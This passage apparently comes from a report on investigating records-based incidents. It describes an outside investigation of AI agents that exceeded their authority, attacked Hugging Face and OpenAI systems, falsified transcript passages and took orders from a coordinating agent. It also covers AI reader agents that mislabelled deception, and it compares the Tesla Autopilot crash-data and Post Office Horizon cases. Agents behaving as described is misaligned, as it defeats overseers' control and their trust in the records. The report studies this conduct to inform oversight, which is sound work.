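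Some transcripts lacked activity because the agents' working environments had been reset, and others seem to have ended too early. Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to make altering or deleting them relatively feasible. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any agent had succeeded in doing so, but they had no transcripts from that day.

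The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the actual time, for example in a reply from a website, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw time *t*<sub>1</sub>, took *n* steps and then saw time *t*<sub>2</sub>, the estimate for step *k* is

*t*<sub>k</sub> = *t*<sub>1</sub> + (*k*/*n*)(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)

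If ten steps were evenly spaced between 10:00 and 10:10, step 4 would fall at 10:04. That estimate would be wrong if the first step had taken eight minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and where the investigators had estimated the time, they were within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but in the housing case even a 12-second error would matter, because the caseworker's whole review took 40 seconds.

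Three people could not read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked selected passages themselves. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case did not make clear that plainly deceptive behaviour was deceptive.

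GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but could not rule out that it had. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been a useful check, although two models can make the same mistake. The investigators say a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in six days without AI.

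The records showed fairly clearly that the agents had exceeded their authority. Their instructions limited them to one permitted way of solving each task, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. They did much of what they did at the request of other agents, which had no authority to give such orders. The investigators could follow these requests from one agent to the next, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

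The investigators also do not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not run experiments on the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling the model was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out tests like the income test in the housing case.

### Who set the limits of the investigation

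OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' unauthorised communication during training in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought in the published version, while the private version had over 100.

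One criticism is that the company under investigation should not choose the questions, supply the evidence and edit the answers. This criticism is strong here because one of the most important questions is whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Most of the evidence on that comes from May, June and early July, and the public knows it mainly through OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

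The investigators say they accepted the terms partly because OpenAI had no duty to let them in and because they feared that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They acknowledge that this concern influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but say they stand by their substantive conclusions. In their published statement, they say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

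OpenAI also gave the investigators more access as they worked. It invited them back twice, answered their questions and provided the larger set of transcripts after they showed how incomplete the first one was. This access supports their conclusions about how the agents behaved, but it does not make up for the excluded questions. An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, even when everyone involved is honest. A regulator or court that can demand records would not need to make the same compromise.

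### Crash data that Tesla said it could not find

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* struggled to obtain the evidence even with a court's backing. In April 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

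The car's computers recorded data about the crash, but Tesla said for years that it could not find some of the most important data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs hired a specialist, known online as greentheonly, to examine data from the car's Autopilot computer. He found the missing data and signs that the car had sent it to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. It denied deliberately hiding anything and called its handling of the data clumsy.

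The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacle ahead and failed to respond properly. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share of the damages came to about $243 million. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data contributed to this one.

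The evidence survived because a copy remained on the car's hardware and somebody outside Tesla could examine it. In the housing case, the equivalent would be a record showing that agent B's supplier received a log it now says it does not have. An investigator should look for signs that a record once existed, such as an upload confirmation or a gap in the sequence numbers, before accepting that it was never made.

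### When courts trusted the wrong records

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when courts rely on records without testing them. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, developed by Fujitsu and introduced by the Post Office in 1999 to track the money in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

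Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more with a law in 2024.

The Post Office could obtain more detailed transaction data from Fujitsu, but often did not request it or give it to the defence. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault therefore had to find evidence of it in a system that others controlled. A shortfall shown by Horizon served as evidence that money was missing, although a software error would have produced the same figure.

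An investigator following the steps above would have treated a software error as a rival explanation and looked for a record that could show which explanation was right. The detailed transaction data might have shown this, and so might a comparison with the records that banks and other organisations kept of the same transactions. Protecting the log against later changes would not have been enough, because some entries were wrong from the start.

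The same mistake would be easy to make in the housing case. The office's records consistently show an income of €1,900, a recommendation and an approval, while the applicant has a single payslip. But the recommendation and the approval both depend on agent B's income figure, so they do not confirm it. The payslip does not depend on that figure and is the better evidence of what the applicant earned in February.
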